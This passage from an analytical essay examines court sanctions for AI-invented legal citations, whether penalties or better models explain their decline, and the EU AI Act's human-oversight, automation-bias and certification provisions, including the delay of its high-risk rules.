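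Until early 2026, penalties and case numbers rose together. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Judges may have raised penalties because cases were multiplying, so the increase doesn't show that the penalties failed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that courts raised them after concluding that milder measures had not deterred people. In a defamation suit against the businessman Mike Lindell, the court wrote that its earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact", as quoted in Reason's *AI in Court*.

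Ordinary fines may be too small and too unlikely to make lawyers check their briefs. Suppose one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case and the court notices half of these. If 27 per cent of the lawyers it catches (158 of 587) pay $3,000, the expected fine is about $20 per brief, the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time. A fine ten times as large would raise that to only about $200. The risk of suspension, or of losing a client, probably gives lawyers a better reason to check.

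The apparent fall followed the record penalties of early 2026, so deterrence may explain part of it. Charlotin attributes most of it to better AI. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study that counts against this explanation. In that study, the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models people were using by the summer of 2026.

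The database could help to show whether penalties or better models caused the fall. People without lawyers, who have no licence to lose, account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. If penalties were the cause, cases involving lawyers should have dropped more steeply than the rest, whereas better models should have reduced cases in both groups.

Fewer invented cases may also mean that the errors have become harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotes or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that later courts had set aside. A clerk who looks up such a citation will find the case and may not check further.

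Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond after someone notices the error. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much less common when the lawyers promptly admitted the mistake. This gives lawyers a stronger incentive to admit errors than to check for them beforehand.

Public distrust of AI seems to have had little to do with the courts' response. Judges acted because false filings wasted their time, and they enforced a rule older than chatbots, that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI and decided against it. The courts have limited how far lawyers can rely on AI's answers, but they have not reduced how often lawyers use it. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used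 AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies the idea of a responsible human to many more decisions. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that score exams, sort CVs or assess credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

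None of this binds anyone yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but amended the Act that year to delay them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025 briefing, updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duties did not change.

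Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Article 14 requires something like a well-placed warning, but Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice. The lawyers in Charlotin's database knew they were responsible for their filings, and many must have heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, but they still filed material that AI had made up.

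Overseers may also overturn good decisions. Suppose they accept 91 per cent of a system's right answers and 26 per cent of its wrong ones, as people who had the full article did in Irons and colleagues' experiment. If the system gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right, they will let through 2.6 of its 10 errors and wrongly overturn 8.1 of its 90 correct decisions. That makes 10.7 errors, compared with 10 for the system alone. Oversight therefore does not guarantee accuracy, though it may still be worth having because a rejected applicant can demand reasons from a person.

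The Act also barely addresses most of the deference found in surveys and experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule is not using what the Act defines as a high-risk system. The rule most relevant to her is the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which has applied since August 2026. But she already knows she is using AI, and labeling AI-written arguments as such hardly changed how much they persuaded people. The Act goes further by banning nine practices outright, including the use of systems that infer employees' emotions at work. In those cases, AI's verdict has no lawful authority.

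Public distrust is at most an indirect cause of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before concern about AI jumped in American polls. The Commission saw distrust as an obstacle to uptake. *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, says the rules ensure that "Europeans can trust what AI has to offer" and lists greater uptake among their intended results.

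Practical problems and economic worries then delayed the law. The bodies that write the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's briefing gives this as one reason for the postponement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) reports that politicians also spoke of cutting burdens and protecting competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels only gained time. Industry usually welcomes arguments about burdens and competitiveness, but that doesn't prove that companies caused the delay.

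### Rules that certify AI

If the Commission is right that regulation builds trust, rules adopted because people distrust AI could increase its authority. When an unregulated program rejects a job applicant, she can object that nobody has ever checked it, but once the program has passed the required assessment, the employer can cite that assessment in reply. The uniform methods that Porter describes similarly protected the army engineers' figures from challenge.

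A certificate may also cover less than people assume. Under the Act, a system that follows the official standards counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. By October 2026 the EU had published one of these standards, on how AI providers manage quality. A company can manage quality well and still sell a program that misjudges a particular applicant. Pupils may likewise take a tool's place on New York's list of approved tools for high schools as approval of its answers.

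Court cases offer slight evidence that a respected name can make people less careful. In one Sixth Circuit case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the established legal database Westlaw. The court warned that the risk of error remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" offer the tool. However, lawyers make the same mistakes with ChatGPT, so the case does not show that Westlaw's name made the lawyer less careful.

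Greater authority for certified AI systems would help if they were more accurate, because people would then rely more on better tools. It would be harmful if a system kept its certificate after an update made it worse, or if overseers stopped checking the system because it was certified. People who doubt that governments can regulate AI may also give a certificate little weight. Regulation is therefore likely to reduce AI's influence where the law bans its use, as in reading employees' emotions, and perhaps increase its credibility where the law sets conditions, as in sorting CVs.
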